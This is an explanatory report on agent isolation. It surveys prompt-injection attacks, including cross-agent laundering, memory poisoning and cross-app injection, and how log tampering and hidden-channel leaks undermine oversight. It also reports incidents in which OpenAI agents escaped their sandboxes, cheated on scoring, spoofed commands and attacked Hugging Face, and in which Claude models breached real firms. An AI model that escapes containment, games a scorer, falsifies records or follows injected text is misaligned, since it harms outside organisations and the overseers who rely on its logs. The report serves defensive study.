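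### Labels between agents

Data can also lose its label when one agent passes work to another. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL. An orchestrator assigns the work, a second agent reads a database and a third sends notifications. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has added a line to the database asking for the data to be emailed to an outside address too.

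The first two agents keep the attacker's line away from their planners, so their plans do not change. The orchestrator then puts the summary, including that line, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the request as its user's instructions and passes it to its planner, which adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses between agents. They prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will make one agent's instructions depend on that data. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to pass any tool's result to any other agent.

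Multi-CaMeL gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The orchestrator can write "send the provided content to the recipient" in the instruction channel, but the content itself, such as a summary, must travel through the data channel with its label. The content never reaches the receiving agent's planner. The interpreter enforces this by refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's result.

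The researchers tested five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when CaMeL protected each agent separately and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against separately protected agents were cases of boundary laundering. Results without CaMeL varied widely by model, with GPT-4.1 carrying out 36.1 percent of the attacks and GPT-5.5 none. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since the benchmark may lack attacks strong enough to succeed against it.

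On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agents had to write their plans before seeing the data. When an agent could not find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the program that called it continued anyway.

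Multi-CaMeL covers systems in which each agent takes work from only one other agent. Agents that share a memory or talk as equals would need further rules. Multi-CaMeL also has a gap that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to false, then changes it to true if an email contains a request for a quick reply. If the email contains no such request, "urgent" stays false and keeps its trusted label, even though its value now reveals that the request was absent.

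Some programming languages can enforce similar rules. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) requires agents to write programs in Haskell, which gives every value and action a type. In the paper's main example, an agent may add an entry to a bibliography only if the entry has the type "Trusted", which only entries fetched from the DBLP database of computer science papers can have. If a program tries to add an invented entry, Haskell rejects the program before it runs. An agent can start another agent only under the same policy or a stricter one.

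### When a log counts as evidence

A log that helps a developer find bugs may be poor evidence in a dispute. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who later changes an entry also changes its hash, which no longer matches the one in the next entry. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs on four levels:

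- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system.

Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

A signed log can omit an action. If the assistant's software sends an email without recording it, the log's hashes and signatures will still be correct. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

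The log therefore has to be out of reach of the part it records. The runtime monitor is a natural place to keep it, since every tool call should already pass through the monitor. But the log would not include actions that bypass the monitor or messages that agents exchange on an unapproved channel. Alice could check for emails missing from the log by comparing it with her mail provider's record of sent mail.

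It is much easier to prove that an agent broke a rule than to prove that it didn't. An auditor can show a violation with one authentic record of a forbidden email and a complete list of the agent's permissions. To show that there was no violation, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any forbidden email.

The auditor must also be able to understand the entries. Jing notes that compliance guidance asks for the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it accessed, what it did, whether the policy allowed it and the time. The system should record these details as each event happens instead of reconstructing them afterwards. Even with these details, an auditor can't interpret "clicked at 812, 640" without a picture of the screen or "sent VAR3" without the value of VAR3.

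*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging the agent's reasoning too, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These logs could help an auditor, but the reasoning is more text from the same model and may not give the real cause of an action. The document also makes whoever runs the orchestration responsible for keeping records consistent across agents.

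Detailed logs create another risk, because a full record of Alice's assistant would contain her reset code. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes that an operator remove secrets from a record and sign a statement about the removal before sharing the record. It also proposes letting auditors replay a recorded run under controlled conditions to check the sequence of events.

### Hidden content in readable text

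A complete log in plain English can still contain information that its reader misses. Suppose Alice has eight free hours on Thursday, and her assistant lists them all correctly. Eight items can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, which is enough to represent any of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes. If an injected instruction told the model to encode the reset code in the order of the list, the attacker could recover it from the reply, while a person reading the log would see eight correct times in a slightly odd order.

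Software can prevent this trick by sorting the times before it sends them. Free text is harder to control because its writer makes many small choices. Fourteen choices between two equally natural wordings could carry a four-digit code. The sender and recipient would have to share the scheme, and a model would have to apply it accurately, but a reader who doesn't know the scheme may have no reason to suspect anything.

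Labels have an advantage here, because the monitor doesn't need to find the hidden message. If the model had read the reset code before it wrote the list, the list would have the code's label and the monitor would block it from reaching the stranger. But labels protect only data that somebody has marked as secret. Two agents could use the same trick to coordinate their actions without revealing any such data, and every message would pass the check.

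Peters-Gill and colleagues cite research suggesting that an observer may have to combine evidence from several agents to detect such collusion. They also warn that the traditional approach of listing possible hidden channels and reducing their capacity may not be enough as agents become more strategic.

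## What can be proved about an isolated system

An attacker can hide Alice's reset code in the order of her free hours by making the order depend on the code. The log of a single run can't show this dependence, so a proof that rules out such leaks has to compare runs with different codes. Researchers have produced such proofs for some isolated designs, under assumptions about the planner, the monitor and what the attacker can see.

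### Noninterference

Noninterference means that two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the observer. Let O(s, u) be everything an attacker sees when the user's secrets are s and the attacker's own text is u. An assistant has this property if

O(s₁, u) = O(s₂, u) for all s₁, s₂ and u

Suppose the reset code is 4821 in one run and 7390 in another, and the same emails arrive in both. The stranger must receive exactly the same messages in both runs, with the free hours in the same order. The assistant fails if any email makes the messages differ.

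The matching property for untrusted input swaps the roles. Let T(s, u) be the part of the result that ought to be trustworthy, such as the account that receives a payment. The requirement is

T(s, u₁) = T(s, u₂) for all u₁, u₂ and s

Whatever the attacker writes, the money goes to the same account.

### The theorem of the LLMbda calculus

The LLMbda calculus, first published in February 2026, is a small formal language in which every value carries a label and programs can fork or clear a conversation. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves noninterference for every program in the language, including agents whose model writes new code as they run. A similar theorem for Fides covers only one particular agent loop.

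A single theorem covers both secrets and untrusted input because it holds for an observer at any label level. An observer who sees only public values learns nothing about the secrets. Changing the untrusted input makes no difference to what an observer sees if they see only trusted values.

Language models complicate the definition because two runs can differ by chance. The theorem therefore compares the probabilities of the visible results and allows for runs that never finish. Suppose that with one reset code the assistant answers "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent. With another code it answers "yes" 60 percent of the time, "no" 30 percent, and gives no answer in the other 10 percent. The theorem permits this difference because the results would match if the unfinished runs had all ended in "no". It does not permit 70 percent "yes" and 30 percent "no", because then every run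 finishes and the answers still depend on the code.

In general, two sets of probabilities over results are compatible if a third set, adding up to at most 1, gives every result at least as high a probability as each of them does. If d₁ and d₂ are the chances of not finishing, the statistical distance between the visible results is at most (d₁ + d₂)/2. In the permitted example, this is 5 percent.

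A run that breaks a policy also counts as unfinished, so the theorem does not prevent an attacker who notices that no answer came from learning something about a secret. One such leak is small, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop outside the interpreter that tracks its labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

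The theorem assumes that the probability of each model reply depends only on the conversation so far, which would be false if the provider kept a hidden memory shared between threads. It also assumes that the developer labels every source correctly and puts a check in front of every sensitive tool. It assumes nothing about the content of the replies. The calculus treats tools and data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation.

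A second theorem shows that endorsement weakens the guarantee about trust but not the one about secrecy. For example, if a plan endorses the weekday in a stranger's email, the weekday becomes trusted, but this cannot make the reset code public.

Randori, an agent written in the calculus, practises each plan on an artificial bank until the plan works, and only then runs it on the real one. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared with 67 percent for CaMeL without policy checks and 38 percent for CaMeL with them. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so these figures are imprecise.

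Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make a payment by following the instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner can endorse data in advance, and it had endorsed this file. Without endorsement, the labels block this attack, but Randori also completed fewer tasks (with Qwen3.7-plus, 30 of 48 runs instead of 36). In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it.

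### Why a useful assistant needs exceptions

Alice's assistant violates noninterference even when nobody attacks it. If Alice is free at ten in one run and at two in another, an honest stranger receives different replies. The assistant would satisfy the definition only if it sent the same reply whatever her calendar contained.

A designer could label her free hours as public, but then noninterference would no longer protect them. Declassification is more precise because it adds a named exception, such as "free hours may go to someone who asks for a meeting". Paying a bill would need another exception for an account number, and booking a flight would need one for a passport number. Somebody has to write a policy for each task. If the policy is too narrow, the task fails, and if it is too broad, an attacker can exploit it.

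Dongol also objects that such a policy describes what an agent may release, when the question is what an injection adds. A stricter rule, robust declassification, forbids an attacker from influencing what the agent releases. This rules out even the honest version of Alice's plan, because the stranger's email determines whether the agent releases her free hours. The designer would have to endorse that decision as a further exception.

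Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, instead define security through the context of each action. The agent must pursue an objective that the user authorised, each action must serve that objective, instructions must come from an authenticated source, and information flows must respect permissions. Checking all this requires a function that identifies which input the model was following when it acted. Siu and colleagues present this function as an ideal that real defences can only approximate.

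### Relative security

Dongol's definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. This comparison doesn't require tracing each action to its cause.

The idea comes from research on processors that save time by predicting which instructions to run next. Attacks such as Spectre exploit these predictions to extract secrets, so researchers compare the processor with one that makes no predictions.

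Let A(s, u) be what the attacker sees of the real agent and R(s, u) what the attacker sees of the reference. Here s includes everything already in the agent's memory. In a simplified form, relative security requires that for every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂:

if A(s₁, u) ≠ A(s₂, u) for some u, then R(s₁, u′) ≠ R(s₂, u′) for some u′

The meeting reply passes because the texts u and u′ may differ. Suppose Alice is free at ten in one calendar and at two in another. The injected line "send your calendar" lets the attacker tell the two calendars apart, but so would an ordinary meeting request sent to the reference agent, so the injection reveals nothing extra.

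If the calendar stays fixed but the reset code changes from 4821 to 7390, the line asking for the code makes the real agent send different messages. No email can make the reference's messages differ in this way, because the plan never sends the code. The real agent therefore fails, and this result doesn't require a policy that mentions reset codes.

The definition also lets the designer work out only what the plan itself discloses, without imagining every possible injection. If the reference discloses at most Alice's calendar, so does every relatively secure agent with that plan.

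The comparison of pairs ignores how quickly an attacker can learn a secret. Suppose an assistant lets callers guess a four-digit booking code and replies only whether the guess is right, but an injection makes it send the whole code. A caller could already tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so the assistant still counts as relatively secure. But the attacker now gets the code in one message, when finding it by guessing could have taken up to 9,999 tries.

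Dongol offers a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which u′ must depend only on what the attacker wrote, not on the secrets. The booking assistant fails this test because a fixed guess of 1234 cannot distinguish 4821 from 7390.

A monitor that refuses every call passes both versions, because the reference runs under the same monitor and has its calls refused too. Tightening a monitor can make a passing agent fail. Suppose the plan sends a report to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent send the same report through a web request. The agent passes as long as the planned message goes out. If the monitor blocks that message but still allows the web request, the reference no longer discloses the report, so the injected request counts as a leak and the agent fails.

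### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that makes the monitor revoke tools when the agent reads untrusted text. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent has already looked up her account number, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with that number in it. Her plan doesn't involve fetching anything, so the monitor can revoke the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still try to follow the instruction, but the call fails and Alice gets her summary.

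The fence theorem extends this to every plan. It guarantees relative security under these conditions:

1. A trusted interpreter runs a plan that the planner fixed before the agent read any untrusted text.
2. At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call.
3. No later trusted input gives those tools back.
4. Each injected instruction produces a single tool call.
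5. The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. The calls themselves may contain any secret.
6. The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing or the refused calls.
7. The run eventually ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must not be able to go on obeying injections forever.

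The theorem covers every way a model might mistake text for an instruction to use the revoked tools, so it doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference. When the model makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it and the attacker sees nothing, so the reference can wait. Every other step comes from the plan, and both agents take it with the same result. Because each real run is matched with a reference run that has the same attacker text, the theorem also establishes uniform relative security.

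The fourth condition excludes injections that change the plan's data. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan reads an email and sends it back to its author. An injected program makes no calls but replaces the stored email with a secret, and the plan's own send call then leaks the secret. A second theorem covers injected programs if a sandbox discards their changes and the monitor blocks their reads as well as their calls.

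*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to two other properties. Integrity traditionally concerns what an attacker can change, and robustness concerns whether an attacker can influence what a system releases. A fence provides relative versions of both, again as long as it covers every tool an injection could call and no trusted input restores any of those tools.

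### Early, middle and late fences

A plan can also raise the fence itself by calling a lock that disables the send tool. Dongol compares three places to put the call:

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in memory |
| Early | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

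The late fence leaves a gap between reading the secret and locking. The middle fence closes that gap but would still not protect Alice, whose reset code was in memory before the plan began. Only the early fence protects the agent against all single-call injections.

Programmers can protect a processor by placing a barrier just before the instruction that would leak. But an injection adds its own instruction, which the model may follow at any point after reading it. The monitor in the fence theorem therefore revokes the tools as part of allowing the first read, before the text reaches the model.

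An agent that handles a series of requests must eventually regain any tools it has lost. For example, suppose an agent reads a secret report each day, posts it to a private workspace and then reads an email. The agent regains the send tool with each new report, but yesterday's email is still in its context, so the model can follow an attacker's instructions in that email and send the attacker today's report. Starting a fresh session for each request solves this, provided the new session clears the old text.

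A fence on the send tool would stop Alice's assistant from answering meeting requests. The assistant could keep the tool if the model that handles the reply received only a value in a fixed form, such as a weekday. Dongol proves that if the model never treats the permitted values as instructions, the agent behaves exactly like the reference under any plan and any monitor. That condition is still an assumption about the model, but it is far easier to believe for "Thursday" than for a whole email. Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it requires a similar assumption, and a worst-case model can ignore the marks.

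### Approving a tool or an exact call

Alice could instead approve each reply before it goes out. The result depends on whether she approves the use of the tool or the exact message.

Suppose a user reads and approves the draft "Thursday at three", and her approval permits the next call to the send tool. Before the plan sends her reply, the model follows an injected instruction and calls the tool to send private data. The monitor allows this call because an approval is available, then blocks her reply because the approval has been used. A limit of one email per task fails in the same way if the injected call comes first, but it works if the plan sends its one email before reading anything untrusted.

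If the approval covers only the exact message, the monitor blocks the private data but still lets "Thursday at three" go out. Dongol proves that this design is secure against every injected send call, provided that the attacker sees only the messages and the model does not obey injections forever. This is more useful than a fence for Alice's assistant, because the assistant can still answer strangers.

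But the proof takes the approved message as given. If Alice approves a draft that contains the reset code, the reference sends the code too, so sending it doesn't violate the definition. The design could realistically fail this way, since most testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment failed to refuse a dangerous command.

### The dual-model pattern with and without tags

In the dual-model pattern, an injection cannot add a tool call, but it can change the quarantined model's answer. Dongol considers a plan that gives the quarantined model both a stranger's email and Alice's private notes, has it write a reply, and sends that reply. The reply should use only the email, but an injection can make the model quote the notes, and without tags the plan sends them.

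*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* concludes that the same design has relative integrity but not relative robustness, because an answer computed from secrets can still reach a call that was already in the plan.

With tags like CaMeL's, the reply is marked private because the notes helped to produce it. The monitor blocks it, so the design is secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the monitor also blocks the honest reply, and the task never succeeds. A better plan for Alice would give the quarantined model only the email, so that it couldn't quote the notes.

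Tags on data can still miss what a plan's decisions reveal. Suppose the quarantined model again reads the notes and the email, and the plan sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows either message. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, which leaks one bit. This example models CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values according to the decisions behind them and is meant to close this gap, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

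### Timing and visible refusals

Exact approval is secure only if the attacker cannot time the messages. Suppose an injection makes the model try to send a piece of private data just before the approved reply. The monitor refuses unless the data happens to be identical to the reply, in which case it allows the injected call and refuses the planned one. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step earlier when the data matches, so the timing reveals whether there was a match. This leak is small for a reset code, which would rarely match, but it could matter if the data had only a few possible values.

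Refusals can also reveal secrets. In one example, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. The attacker cannot see the tool, but an injection makes the model call it. If the refusal produces an error message that the attacker can see, the attacker learns the setting. The tagged dual-model design has a similar problem if it shows the contents of refused requests, which may include the private notes. Showing only which tool the monitor refused is harmless in that design.

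An attacker can sometimes learn a secret from the number of messages. Suppose the monitor allows the agent to fetch a newsletter but no other page, and an injected instruction makes the model request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0. The definition for an attacker who sees only messages doesn't rule out this leak, because it compares only runs with equal numbers of messages. The definition that includes timing does rule it out. The fence theorem still holds because its proof matches the whole sequence of messages.

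### What the proofs assume

Dongol's theorems apply only to software that meets seven assumptions. Each could fail in a system like Alice's:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A trusted interpreter runs the plan | The model can skip or change steps |
| Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor | The agent uses a browser that bypasses it |
| Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | New emails enter the context automatically |
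| Refused requests have no effect the attacker can see | The stranger receives an error message |
| The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or what the agent does internally | A reply to Alice loads an image from the attacker's server |
| A fresh session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | An instruction survives in long-term memory |
| The attacker cannot write to trusted sources | Strangers' invitations appear in Alice's calendar |

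The last failure is easy to overlook, because many people would consider their own calendar a trusted source.

The theory covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes Alice's calendar without revealing anything is out of scope. It also excludes systems of several agents, side channels such as the encrypted traffic between a user and a model, and search engines run by an attacker, who could read a secret in the query and choose the results accordingly. It leaves out many ordinary agents as well, because they choose each action after seeing the previous result and so have no fixed plan for a reference agent to run.

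The planner has to be trustworthy as well. If it wrote the leak into the plan, the reference would leak too and the agent would pass.

Both groups had software check their proofs. Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle for about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs, many produced with Claude's help. This checking makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but it cannot show that a company's software matches the definitions. Dongol's 25 example agents are small tests of the theory, not working versions of CaMeL or other products. Garby and colleagues narrow the gap between proof and software because their theorems apply to the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model.

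### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeLoT, which converts a CaMeL plan into a model of every path it could take, proves a different kind of property. It cannot compare runs with different secrets, but it can check the order of steps in a particular plan and whether a required step happens at all. Its rules use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For an agent that handles security incidents, one rule is

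always(create_ticket ⇒ eventually(resolve or escalate))

If a plan opens a ticket, every path from there must resolve it or pass it to the response team. A plan that opens the ticket and then does nothing breaks this rule, though it may well be relatively secure. CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time, so they cannot naturally express this kind of rule.

Nikolaou and colleagues took one safe plan and made seven unsafe versions, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result mainly confirms that the checker works. CaMeLoT also caught problems in plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to careless requests, such as a request to skip an approval because time was short.

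Checking plans in advance cannot replace the runtime monitor. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo's tools. The other six depended on facts unknown at the planning stage, such as who could read a shared file. When the researchers ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, 22 plans failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems made the same allow-or-block decision on 59 of the remaining 75. Most differences arose because CaMeL blocked a plan using runtime information.

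CaMeLoT leaves most questions of secrecy to CaMeL for the same reason. In Alice's case, it could check that a plan takes the recipient's address from a trusted source, but it would rely on CaMeL's runtime labels to keep the reset code out of the message.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model proposes requirements in a fixed set of forms, such as "this tool must run before that one" or "only these side effects may occur". Ordinary software rejects any proposal that is malformed or names an unknown tool, then translates the rest into temporal logic, so the model doesn't write formulas directly. A well-formed rule can still misrepresent what the user wanted.

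## How isolation has failed in deployed systems

The proofs about Alice's assistant assume, among other things, that a monitor sees every action. Companies have released agents that do not meet this condition, and have run others in test environments that were less isolated than the companies thought. In the known cases, people usually relied on a boundary that had a gap or did not exist.

### Eleven attacks on real products

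*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on commercial agents, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. For each attack, it lists the security principles that the product violated:

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow: sensitive data must not reach untrusted places | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
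| Tamper resistance: outsiders cannot alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 |

Every attack violated secure information flow, so that category does not distinguish them. The other counts depend partly on judgement. For an attack on the code editor Cursor, the paper's description lists four violated principles, but its summary table marks only two. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher's blog, so they are not a representative sample. The paper argues that its principles could have prevented the attacks, but does not test this by rebuilding a product and repeating an attack.

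### Channels nobody checked

One of the eleven attacks exploited the memory feature in ChatGPT's macOS app. The app treated its memory as a trusted record of the user's preferences, but a hostile web page or document could add instructions that made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The instructions stayed in memory, so starting a new conversation did not help. The app did not check what was written to its memory or what it sent to the internet, and closing either channel would have stopped the theft.

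Other agents have unchecked channels between their tools. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May 2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar open-source assistants. These run on the user's computer, can handle files, email and calendars, and accept skills written by strangers. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so when several programs run in sequence, each receives only what the previous one passes on. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate equivalent in any of the four assistants. Each assistant's tools put their results in one shared context, where the output of a malicious or faulty tool can influence the next call.

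One of the four, NemoClaw, runs the whole agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic. This limits what the agent can do to the computer but does not separate the tools from each other. If Alice's assistant ran on NemoClaw, the stranger's email and the reset code could still end up in the same context. Pirch and colleagues think it is feasible to give each tool call a context with only the data it needs. They chose the most popular project of each of four types and left out coding agents, so their finding does not cover every kind of agent.

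*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, June 2026) reported a similar weakness in ChatGPT. Users can connect apps from outside developers, and the catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share its context, so one app can plant text there that changes how ChatGPT uses another. In the paper's example, a malicious app adds an instruction to replace Tokyo with Osaka in hotel searches. When the user later asks for a hotel in Tokyo, ChatGPT uses a legitimate booking app to search in Osaka instead. A second type of attack makes ChatGPT use the legitimate app immediately, without a request from the user. Wang, Jha and Lin demonstrated both types on six ChatGPT models.

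The honest app's developer can do little about this, because the false request comes from ChatGPT. Checking an app's code before publication is not enough either, since some apps write the text they add while running. The same shared context lets a user find a flight with one app and add it to a calendar with another, which is much of the reason for having apps in a chat. Wang and colleagues therefore call the problem architectural and say a patch will not fix it. They reported it to OpenAI, but it had not been fixed when they wrote the paper. IsolateGPT shows that apps can work together without sharing a context, though its users have to approve the exchanges.

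### Permissions nobody needed

Devin came with a testing tool that could make a program on its own machine reachable from the internet. Another of the eleven attacks used a hostile website to make Devin publish its entire file system with this tool. Devin did not need the tool to read a website, but still had access to it while reading one.

Claude Code asked for approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its developers exempted one command that could also send data out. A hostile code file could therefore make the agent send a user's secret keys to an attacker without approval.

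Unnecessary permissions are easier to recognise after an attack than before one, because most permissions are useful for something. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine and makes the company's developers more productive. Anthropic argues that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but acknowledges that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Isolation that was adequate when an agent could only edit a few files may be inadequate once the agent can shut down a service.

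### Shared infrastructure at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had told them to. OpenAI's report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both published in August, describe what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

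The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work alone. But they all used the same internal service to install software packages. That service could reach the internet, and agents could store data in it, so it connected the sandboxes to each other and to the outside world. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies violations of complete mediation, secure information flow and least privilege in this one service.

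In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, creating a message board. By late May, agents were also using the service to reach the internet, and in early July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access, so it rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also happened to wipe the message board, but the company had not yet understood what the board and the internet access meant for containment. By July 8, the agents had internet access again, and they soon had a new board.

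OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and downloading four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

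### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Agents on the board had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they obtained their answers. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their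 task, but joined in anyway.

Separate sandboxes gave little protection against messages on the board. An agent could read a stranger's text there and change what it was doing, much as Alice's assistant might after reading a hostile email. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out email, Slack or shared documents could take the place of the package service. A message that hijacked Alice's assistant and made it send the same message to other people's assistants could spread like a computer worm, even if each assistant had its own sandbox.

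The agents also tried to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful spoofing, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, though the two findings may concern different records.

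The independent report's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators say they marked any important omissions. They focused on July 7 to 13 and did not verify OpenAI's own report, so the account of May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

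### Reduced safeguards and later fixes

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum cyber abilities, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The agents also lacked the usual system prompts and the automatic review of risky actions. Without these safeguards, the test depended more on isolation. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, accounted for roughly 5 percent, according to Redwood Research.

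After the incident, OpenAI tested how often agents attacked infrastructure outside their task. With the software and system prompt from its coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of the rate with a simple research prompt. This preliminary result suggests that the same models would have been much less likely to attack under normal conditions, but the package service would still have connected the sandboxes.

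OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers. It also restricts network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, so an agent that gets past one restriction should still face the other. OpenAI is also expanding a system in which AI monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff. It estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate knowing how the attack happened, so a better test will be whether the monitors catch a different kind of attack.

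### A wrong configuration at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in an isolated environment, but a "configuration error" had connected them to the internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

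Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. All three at first thought the real systems were part of the simulation, but they reacted differently when they found evidence that the targets were real. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the test environment belonged to a third party and that the review found six affected runs among 141,006. That rate, about one in 23,500, measures how often a model broke into a real system rather than how often someone misconfigured a test.

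Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment. That phrase fits the OpenAI case better than the Anthropic one, because OpenAI had blocked direct internet access and its agents found a way around the block. Anthropic's models could use the connection that the configuration had given them.

The earliest breach was in April, but Anthropic found it only when it reviewed the transcripts in July. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the company suspended all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the first day of the review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and strengthened its security procedures. Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes as if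 it alone were responsible, although an outside partner was involved. This is sensible, since a company that relies on someone else's sandbox still needs to check that the network is disconnected.

### People who approved too readily

A hostile entry in Jira, which software teams use to track their work, could make the Cursor editor leak passwords for cloud services from a developer's computer. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval for actions involving Jira, or for nearly all actions. Someone who does this to save time may not realise that outsiders can sometimes write Jira entries.

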